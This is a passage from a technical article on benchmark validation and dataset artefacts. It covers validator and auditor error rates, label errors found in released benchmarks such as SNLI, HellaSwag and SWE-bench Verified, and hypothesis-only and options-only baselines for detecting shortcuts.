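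Geng and colleagues blame the difficulty of the task rather than careless workers. One image was claimed to show a protest in Kerala but actually showed one in Dhaka. GPT-4o correctly recorded the Kerala protest as the claimed event, but both validators rejected the label, probably because they confused the claimed event with the real one.

The 0.7% may be somewhat low, because the researchers were checking their own dataset and could see GPT-4o's labels. But most of the objections would be unfounded even if the rate were much higher, because false alarms easily outnumber faults when faults are rare. A validator who wrongly rejects 5% of sound items will raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 items, compared with 7 real faults at a rate of 0.7%.

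### Correcting for the auditor's own mistakes

Known items can measure an auditor's mistakes as well as a validator's. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) did this for ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of hard-to-classify images. One volunteer judged whether the labels of 200 images were right, without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and called 41% of those labels wrong.

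The volunteer's task also included 30 control images on which two earlier relabelling projects agreed. Half had correct labels and half had wrong ones. The volunteer accepted all 15 correct labels. They decided on 14 of the 15 wrong labels and missed 4 of those 14 (29%).

Let p be the true share of wrong labels, f_c the share of wrong labels that the annotator calls correct, and f_w the share of correct labels that the annotator calls wrong. The annotator will then call this share of labels wrong:

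p_obs = p × (1 − f_c) + (1 − p) × f_w

Solving for p gives the correction formula:

p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

The corrected share is 57% with p_obs = 0.41, f_w = 0 and f_c = 0.29. Its 95% interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, mainly because there were few controls.

The same formula can change the estimate for the 1,000-item benchmark, whose auditors rejected 3% of the accepted items in their sample. Suppose that, on control items, these auditors reject 1% of sound items and miss 20% of faulty ones. The corrected residual error rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.20) = 2.5%, so about 23 faulty items remain and the catch rate rises from 68% to 72%. If the auditors instead reject 3% of sound items, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone could explain all six rejections.

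When faults are this rare, the builder needs a very precise estimate of the auditors' false alarm rate, which takes hundreds of control items known to be sound. Guo's volunteer made no false alarms on 15 such items, but someone who wrongly rejects 18% of sound items would also make none on 15 about one time in twenty.

### Second checks of released benchmarks

Researchers have also re-checked many benchmarks after release. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They trained a model on each dataset, used it to estimate how likely each label was, and flagged the items whose given label seemed least likely compared with an alternative. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where workers judged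 only a random sample of the flagged items. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted the given label.

This definition includes items on which people disagree. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the workers confirmed 725 errors, but they reached no majority on 552 of these.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-checked fifteen older benchmarks to produce what they call "platinum" versions. They took random subsets of the larger benchmarks, gave the questions to several leading language models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers and removed badly written questions.

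The validation pass caught 336 faulty items among the 3,062 in the fourteen benchmarks without images. Only 26 had a wrong answer that could simply be corrected. The other 310 had a fault in the question itself, such as a contradiction or missing information.

The three reading benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, were especially bad, with faults in 209 of 750 questions (28%). Many of these questions had acceptable answers that the benchmark didn't list. SQuAD 2.0 also includes deliberately unanswerable questions. A worker made one of them, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were faulty by the paper's detailed count, although its introduction gives 5%.

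Before HellaSwag's release, a language model wrote wrong endings for its short texts, software selected the endings that a model rated most plausible, and people validated the resulting items. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge all 10,042 items in the public validation set. On a subsample, Gemini agreed with two sets of human annotations about as well as the two sets agreed with each other.

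Gemini found several correct options in 8.0% of items and a wrong labelled answer in 1.1%. The prompt included the answer labelled correct, so the second figure may be too low. Gemini found several correct options in 11.7% of items based on video descriptions and 6.2% of items from the how-to site WikiHow.

The share of faulty items also depends on what counts as a fault. Chizhov and colleagues found wildly implausible wrong options in 85.1% of items, and these make a question too easy without making its answer wrong. Chizhov and colleagues also cite a 2023 blog post in which Chen found errors in 36% of 300 sampled items.

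SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that people selected from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, in an even more direct attempt to remove bad items. In each task, a model has to fix a problem in a real software project, and automated tests decide whether the fix works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new audit of the tasks that models often failed, which were 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

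For *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests whether misleading text throws models off, six members of the authors' research group audited 150 released items chosen before annotation began. They confirmed only one faulty item, which the authors left in the release. But the annotators assumed that the underlying facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended design, so the result does not cover wrong answers inherited from the source data.

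| Benchmark | First check | Second check | Items that the second check covered | Faulty among these | Faulty in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten test sets | Varied | Northcutt and colleagues, with five crowd workers per item | Items that a model flagged | 51% on average | At least 3.3% on average |
| Fourteen text benchmarks | Varied | Vendrow and colleagues | Items that any model missed, mostly from random subsets | Not reported | At least 11% of the items drawn |
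| HellaSwag | Human validators | Chizhov and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | All 10,042 public validation items | 8.0% with several correct options, 1.1% with a wrong best answer | The same |
| SWE-bench Verified | Human screeners | OpenAI | About 138 tasks that models often failed | At least 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
| MisleadQA | The builders' own screening | Six annotators from the same research group | 150 items, sampled by category | 0.7% | Up to about 4% |

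The 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified is 27.6% multiplied by 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. If models could never pass these tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, so faulty tests may have accounted for most of the remaining failures. A model can still pass a faulty test if its solution happens to match what the test expects, or if it saw the original fix in training, which is the other problem OpenAI reported. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of its own results.

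### Random samples and suspicious items

OpenAI, Northcutt and colleagues, and Vendrow and colleagues all concentrated on items that models found difficult or improbable. This finds faults efficiently, because even good models fail items whose answer key is wrong, but faults are much more common among these items than in the whole benchmark.

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, all of which people had independently relabelled. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

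| Images to re-read | Share of the set | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Those that one standard classifier gets wrong | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Rechecking only the images that every classifier got wrong would show that most of their labels were faulty, but would miss about four fifths of the wrong labels in the set. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is therefore probably far higher than the benchmark's overall rate. The 16.4% is the rate if the other 362 tasks are all sound, so it is a minimum. The whole-set shares reported by Northcutt and colleagues and by Vendrow and colleagues are also minimums. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 5.8% of ImageNet labels, about half the rate from the complete relabelling, though the two projects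 defined errors differently.

The same effect can make a benchmark worse before its release. Some builders make a test hard by keeping only the items that current models get wrong, which also gathers items with wrong labels. For example, ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong, but Guo found no correct label for 32% of the images that came from ImageNet.

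Human selection can offset this. ImageNet-A also started from images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear images of single objects. Guo's volunteer called 10% of ImageNet-A's labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Guo also lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, among the benchmarks built from items that models fail. The image results don't show how many of its answers are wrong, and finding out would require an audit of its own questions.

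*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document test, searched for errors mainly among questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper calls this a "biased slice" and states that the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unmeasured. On about 95 further questions, a capable system disagreed with the official answer, but the paper could not prove the answer wrong and left it unchanged.

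Benchmark builders can combine a search for suspicious items with a small random check of the rest. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long-running conversations, used a model that took no part in building the data to review all 1,533 items. The researchers then checked the model's findings against the source conversations. Of the 353 items they went back to, they changed or withdrew 245 and left 108 as they were. They also read 119 of the items the model had not flagged and found no wrong answers. If 2.5% of the unflagged items had wrong answers, a random sample of 119 would include none of them only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably no higher than 2.5%.

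## Testing a benchmark for artefacts by withholding part of each item

An auditor who re-reads items one at a time will find nothing wrong with the "not" edition of the toy benchmark. To find artefacts, researchers hide the part of each item that a reader would need to answer it and measure how often a model still picks the right answer. They call this score a partial-input baseline. For NLI they usually hide the premise, which gives a hypothesis-only baseline. For multiple-choice benchmarks they usually hide the question, leaving only the options.

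The first four steps below come from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). The other two help interpret the result.

1. Choose which part of the items to keep.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
4. Score it on the reduced test items.
5. Compare the score with what a model would get by always giving the most common label, or by guessing among the options.
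6. Split the test items into "easy" ones, which the partial-input model gets right, and "hard" ones, which it gets wrong, and score ordinary models on each part.

Gururangan and colleagues followed this procedure with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for that baseline.

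These scores include lucky guesses. Suppose the classifier recognises the correct label for a share k of SNLI items and guesses the rest with 34.3% success. Then k + (1 − k) × 0.343 = 0.670, so k is about 0.50. By this estimate, the hypothesis alone is enough to identify the label in about half of SNLI and 29% of MultiNLI, and the classifier labelled about a quarter of SNLI's "easy" items correctly by luck.

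Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table gives MultiNLI figures for a development set because the test labels were not public.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Pairs (approximate) | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
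| MultiNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Software converted another dataset | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Software converted another dataset | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
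| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Software converted another dataset | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Add-one RTE illustrates why the comparison in step 5 matters. The model scored 85.3% on it by giving every pair the same label, so the high score alone is not evidence of artefacts.

The gain over the most common label is largest for SNLI, at 35 points, where people wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label. Software-generated data can contain clues too. On SPR, which was built that way, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that read both sentences. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest. A neural network may fail to learn patterns from a few thousand examples, so these results are weak evidence that the datasets are free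 of such clues.

A hypothesis-only model trained on one dataset can also be tested on another. Proebsting and Poliak trained one on SNLI's human-written hypotheses, and it scored 72% on SNLI but 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written for the same task. The clues it had learned from the human-written hypotheses were even more reliable in GPT-4's.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues retrained three of the strongest NLI models of the time, giving them both sentences, and scored them on the easy and hard parts of the test set. Accuracy on the hard part was 12 to 16 points lower than on the whole test set, and 21 to 30 points lower than on the easy part. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts.

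Later models lost less. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, scored newer models on the same hard part of SNLI:

| Model | Whole SNLI test | Hard part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 15.3 points |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 13.8 points |
| BERT | 90.5% | 80.3% | 10.2 points |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | 82.7% | 9.0 points |

The first two rows are from Gururangan and colleagues.

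Liu and colleagues also made a harsher split. They collected phrases of up to three words, with gaps allowed, for which more than 80% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing the phrase had the same label. A test item was easy if all the collected phrases in it pointed to the gold label and hard if all of them pointed to other labels. One hard item has the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The word "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, but the gold label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy items and 75.8% on the hard ones.

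Artefacts may not explain all of the difference. When researchers select items that a model gets wrong, they also select items with wrong or disputable labels, as Guo found with ImageNet. A hypothesis with a typical contradiction word and a mistaken entailment label would end up in the hard part, and a good model would lose a point on it. The hard part also has its own patterns. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions containing "no" creates a new artefact, because the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed items.

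A model that can exploit artefacts may still use the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes experiments with edited contexts, using items that a partial-input model is bound to get wrong. Models given the whole item got most of them right. The paper concludes that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, not proof that they are. The warning still matters to a benchmark builder, because the ordinary score does not distinguish a model that uses the premise from one that ignores it.

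### Counting single words

A hypothesis-only score shows how much the hypotheses give away, but not which words are responsible. The formula for pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues used to rank words, is:

PMI = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) )

This equals the logarithm of the label's share among sentences with the word, divided by its share overall.

*OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson et al., 2020) describes a Chinese NLI corpus of about 56,000 pairs, written by 145 language students. The word for "any" appeared 472 times in the hypotheses, and 439 of these (93.0%) were in contradictions. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and the contradiction label is log(0.930 / 0.333), or about 1.03, close to the paper's reported 1.02. As in SNLI, many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone,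 and a model given only the hypotheses scored about 65%.

PMI does not reflect how much evidence it is based on. A word that occurs only once appears with only one label, so it gets the highest possible value. Researchers therefore set a minimum count or, like Gururangan and colleagues, add a constant (100 in their case) to every count.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced these adjustments with a standard statistical test. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ the share expected if the word carried no information. Then:

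z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

For "any", this gives (0.930 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 472) = 27.5. One would expect about 157 contradictions, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the actual number is 27.5 standard deviations higher. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing so many will produce some large values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a very strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5.

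The next table compares "any" with two invented words from a corpus with three equally common labels.

| Word | Occurrences | With its favoured label | PMI | z | Extra right answers from the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "any" | 472 | 439 (93%) | 1.03 | 27.5 | about 282 |
| An invented rare word | 10 | 10 (100%) | 1.10 | 4.5 | about 7 |
| An invented common word | 20,000 | 8,000 (40%) | 0.18 | 20.0 | about 1,333 |

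PMI ranks the rare word first and the common word last. The z-statistic puts the rare word below the threshold and the common word far above it, which better matches how many points each word is worth.

In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words than a PMI ranking suggests, including some very ordinary ones. The words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", and "there" has the highest for entailment. Models learn these weak cues. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model a single word as input, its average probability for entailment was 14.7 points higher for words with a high entailment z than for words with a low one. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

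Their calculation also shows why a bigger benchmark does not have weaker artefacts. If a task has two labels and writers discard a share r of the sentences in which a word goes with the less expected label, the word will appear with the expected label in 1 / (2 − r) of cases. When r is a half, that is 67%, however many sentences the writers produce. But z grows with the number of times the word occurs. It is 3.3 for 100 occurrences, which is below the threshold, and 33 for 10,000. The test can therefore miss an artefact in a small benchmark that it would detect in a large one.

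Gardner and colleagues assume that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the answer. This is a demanding standard, since real film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, and a program that sorts reviews for a cinema should use that correlation. Gardner and colleagues argue that a test of understanding has to remove the correlation, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a bad review.

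Single words are only part of the problem. A classifier that Liu and colleagues trained only on SNLI's label-specific words scored 60.2%. It scored 64.4% with phrases of up to three words, and fastText, which used all the words, reached 67.2% in their run.

### What a low score leaves open

A partial-input model that does no better than chance has failed to find a pattern in one part of the items. Feng and colleagues built two altered versions of SNLI to show how much this test can miss. In the simpler version, every item appears three times, once with each label, and the label's name ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction") replaces the premise. A hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance because each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, but a model that sees the whole item can read the answer from the premise.

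A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so in the other version they split the clue between the sentences. They added one of three code words (A, C or E) to the premise and one of another three (B, D or F) to the hypothesis. The combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
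| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither predicts the label by itself, but the two together always give the answer, with no need to read the sentences.

SNLI itself has clues that span both sentences. A BERT model scored 70.1% on the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items it had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun is "camera". The most similar training items were contradictions about children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a person, which seems right for "camera". But another of their examples adds "train" to the hypothesis "A boy is playing with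 toys", and there the noun may help a person somewhat.

Despite this warning, researchers still treat a low score as proof that a benchmark is free of artefacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores between 21% and 29% for two large language models that saw only the hypotheses. The paper compares these with a random baseline of 33.3% and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But a model can score below chance simply by answering "neutral" to almost everything, which is natural when it sees no premise. On a set with equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would be right 33.3% of the time, but its F1 score averaged over the three labels would be only 16.7%, whether or not the hypotheses contained artefacts.

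Training the model on partial items makes a large difference, because a model that is only prompted can use what it already knows but hasn't learned patterns specific to the benchmark. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B only the options of MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge. The model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training on the options of other items.

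Many benchmarks come without training items. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, propose that builders use the test items themselves before release. They apply the idea to questions about images and videos:

1. Remove the images and divide the questions at random into five groups.
2. Train a text-only model on four groups, including their gold answers, and score it on the fifth.
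3. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
4. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any training.

The final step separates what the model already knew from what it learned about the benchmark. Brown and colleagues scored the model by the average probability it gave to the right option, or by a measure of closeness for questions with numerical answers. Training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. Both benchmarks have questions generated from templates, and some answers are much more common than others. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In the 64 CV-Bench questions that ask which of two objects is closer and include a set of books, the books are closer 60 times.

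MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, gave the opposite result. Training changed the score from 34.2 to 33.6, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge GPT-4o already had. Testing without training can also make two quite different benchmarks look alike. Without training, scores were about 25 on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, which its builders had filtered to require images. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

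The method scores each question as well as the whole set. On VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, it took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor. It is stricter than an ordinary evaluation, in which the model has not seen gold answers from the same benchmark. Some of the gain may also come from questions about the same video being placed in different groups.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from several benchmarks and asked GPT-5.1 the questions in two ways. In one, they asked as if the image were attached. In the other, they said the image was missing and asked for the model's best guess, which is how builders often look for questions that need no image. The model did worse when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it scored lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5. Builders who use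 only the "guess" prompt will therefore tend to underestimate how well a model can do from the text alone.

### Scores on recent benchmarks

Chandak and colleagues repeated their training experiment on other benchmarks. Where a benchmark had no training items, they trained on half of the test and tested on the other half. The table shows some of their results, a prompted score for HellaSwag that they cite from Chizhov and colleagues, and two scores from Asadi and colleagues. The last column corrects for guessing in the same way as the SNLI calculation.

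| Benchmark | Hidden part | Model | Score | Guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | text to complete | prompted model | up to 70% | 25% | 60% |
| HellaSwag | text to complete | Qwen3-4B, trained | 87% | 25% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | question | Qwen3-4B, trained | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| MMLU | question | Qwen3-4B, trained | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | question | Qwen3-4B, trained | 41% | 10% | 34% |
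| MMMU-Pro | question and image | Qwen3-4B, trained | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 49% | 20% | 37% |
| MicroVQA | images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 45% | 20% | 31% |

MMMU-Pro's score is striking because its builders first removed questions that text-only models could answer. The answers to MMLU's questions, which come from human exams, are the hardest to guess from part of the item.

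Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without ever receiving an X-ray, it beat all the leading image-reading models on a hidden test set and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

They then adapted the easy and hard split to questions with images by running three models without the images and dropping every question that at least one of them got right. This left only 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 medical questions (26%), and similar shares of MicroVQA and MMMU-Pro.

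These figures overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. A benchmark with no clues would therefore lose about half its items, compared with the 74% that MedXpertQA-MM lost. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating scores on the remaining questions as absolute. GPT-5.1's score on MedXpertQA-MM fell from 65.5% to 41.1% after the filtering, but some of that fall is automatic because the filter had removed every question GPT-5.1 had guessed correctly.

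### What a high score means when the model is strong

A classifier that counts words can succeed without the question only by using patterns in the dataset. A strong language model may instead work out the question from the answer options. If the options are three foods and a poison, it can infer that the question is probably about which one is unsafe to eat, and answer from knowledge.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for this in the models' written reasoning. They gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. One researcher sorted 180 ARC reasoning texts from three models by strategy, and a second agreed on 93% of a sample of 20. In some texts, the model used shallow cues,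 such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, noticed what they had in common, or guessed the question. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning in 83% of cases where the model had answered correctly and in 9% of cases where it had not. On MMLU, the shares were 77% and 13%.

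These figures fit the idea that models succeed by inferring the question, but a model could also pick the right option because it looks odd and then invent a question to suit it. The invented question would often resemble the real one. A model's written reasoning may also not describe how it reached its answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked this in three ways, including whether the written reasoning mentioned cues they had planted, and treat it as soft evidence.

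One of their examples does show a model using a shallow cue. The question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

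The *BenchMarker* audit, which Balepur and colleagues published the following year, turns this distinction into a test for each item:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone, reasoning step by step, and then guess the original question.
2. A majority vote of the three decides whether the item counts as solved.
3. A judge model compares the guessed question with the real one.
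4. An item has a shortcut if the models solved it but the guessed question does not match.

On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of the sampled items from the options alone. (Chandak and colleagues also report 83%, but for another version of the benchmark and with another method.) After Balepur and colleagues set aside the items with a matching question, 6% still counted as having a shortcut. The share was 31% for HellaSwag, 23% for SocialIQA, a crowd-written test of social common sense (the paper's introduction gives 21%), and 12% for MMLU.

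To check the judge, the researchers labelled 271 items themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them on 82%, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%. Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version of kappa, was 0.61, which is acceptable but not strong. The human labels recorded only whether two questions meant the same thing, so the check supports the third step but not the assumption that a matching question rules out a shortcut. Since the models answered before they guessed the question, some items solved by an "odd one out" rule could have passed as harmless. TruthfulQA's true share probably lies between 6% and 83%, and the lower figure depends heavily on that assumption about matching questions.

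Balepur and colleagues scored ten models with and without the flagged items, and the ranking stayed the same. With the question visible, accuracy was 77% on both flagged and unflagged items. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was lower on flagged items (60%) than on unflagged ones (78%), so the shortcuts did not obviously inflate scores there.

A model could also produce a matching question from memory, since benchmarks are public and it may have read the item during training. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve recent models only the options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% and the weakest 9.3%. Either memory or skilful inference would produce this pattern, and they say their test cannot separate the two. Every model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4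 points on average with the options visible. Still, for every model, questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct made up more than half of the total.

A question that a model can infer from its options may still test the intended knowledge, but a memorised one does not. Builders can largely rule out memorisation by running the options-only test on newly written items before release, because no model can have trained on them.

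## What validation does to artefacts

Many of the benchmarks that a model can partly solve without the premise or the question had already been validated. Feng and colleagues explain that validation would miss this fault because people reason about examples one by one, while a model can find patterns that recur across a whole dataset. A validator who reads "Nobody is in a pool" next to a caption about a boy in a pool will rightly confirm the contradiction, but cannot see from a single pair that "nobody is" appears only in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues describe artefacts as a problem with the distribution of the sample.

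If this is right, even validators who never make a mistake will let artefacts through. A made-up example shows that this is nearly true. Suppose people write 1,000 statements about captions, 500 meant to be true and 500 meant to be false. The word "not" appears in 270 of the false ones and 30 of the true ones. Whatever words they use, writers fail 7% of the time, producing a true statement when they meant a false one or the reverse. A crude program answers "false" whenever it sees "not" and "true" otherwise.

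| | Statements with "not" | Of these, gold label "false" | Score of the crude program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before validation | 300 | 90% | 74% |
| Perfect validators drop every faulty item | 279 | 90% | 74% |
| Perfect validators correct every faulty item | 300 | 84% | 71% |

Dropping the faulty items doesn't change how well the word "not" predicts the gold label, because those items are spread evenly over statements with and without it. Correcting their labels makes "not" slightly less predictive, because whether a writer uses the word depends on the label they were asked to write for, and the corrected label is a different one. So perfect validation can weaken an artefact somewhat if the writers made many mistakes, but it cannot remove it.

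The same reasoning applies to expert validators if they also judge single items. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) takes its reference for faulty items from MMLU-Redux, in which experts re-annotated MMLU and marked erroneous and ambiguous questions. The paper discusses artefacts separately, as something to detect by testing whether a score depends on the complete question.

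### Checked items that still give the answer away

Validators checked every test pair in SNLI, yet a classifier that saw only the hypotheses still labelled 67.0% of them correctly. It was trained on the training pairs, about 93% of which no validator had seen. In MultiNLI, validators checked only the development and test pairs, so the classifier was trained entirely on unchecked pairs. On the checked pairs, it still scored 18.5 points higher than always guessing the most common label would. The writers' habits were therefore present in the pairs that validators had approved, though these scores can't show whether the habits were stronger before validation.

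Story Cloze had much stricter validation than SNLI, where an item needs only two of its four validators to confirm the writer's label, so it helps test whether lenient validation is to blame for artefacts. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) paid workers ten cents for each pair of endings and collected 13,500 pairs. They joined each ending to its story and asked three other workers to rate whether the five sentences made sense, on a scale of −1, 0 and 1. They kept a pair only if all three raters gave the story a 1 with the right ending and a 0 with the wrong one. That left 3,742 pairs, or 28%.

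People scored 100% on the items that passed validation, while the best program Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried scored 58.5% on the test set. They took the low machine scores as a strong sign that beating chance would require a richer representation of events. Schwartz and colleagues then reached 72.4% with a classifier that read only the story endings.

The raters judged whole stories, and they were right to give "John was happy about being rejected" a 0. Nothing in the task would have led them to compare the style of the wrong endings with that of the right ones. A filter this strict could even have made the stylistic clue stronger, if the endings removed because a rater hesitated tended to be the subtler wrong ones. Schwartz and colleagues worked only with surviving pairs, so their score doesn't show whether it did.

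In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) analysed the original test's endings and collected new ones with a different crowdsourcing scheme, which overcame some of the biases. The model that had done best on the original test did not perform as well on the new one.

### Same agreement, different clues

The Chinese corpus OCNLI allows a closer look, because Hu and colleagues changed the writing instructions several times and kept the validation procedure the same. They used four protocols:

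1. Writers composed one hypothesis per label, as in MultiNLI.
2. Writers composed three hypotheses per label. The researchers hoped that the second and third would go beyond the easiest idea.
3. Writers composed three per label, and the researchers promised a bonus for varied hypotheses and for contradictions without negators (words such as "no" and "not").
4. Writers composed three per label, but only one of the three contradictions could contain a negator. The researchers checked at random and paid less for violations.

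For each protocol, four validators labelled 16% to 19% of the pairs. The table gives their agreement and the two words most strongly tied to contradiction, with the share of each word's occurrences that were in contradictions. Both Chinese words for "only" became clues to contradiction.

| | One per label | Three per label | Three, with a bonus | Three, with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 1,919 | 1,994 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
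| At least three of five votes match | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| All five votes match | 62.1% | 63.5% | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Strongest clue | "any" (87 of 90) | "any" (97 of 103) | "any" (198 of 212) | "only" (179 of 216) |
| Next clue | "no" (582 of 750) | "no" (721 of 912) | "ever" (131 of 137) | "only" (207 of 280) |

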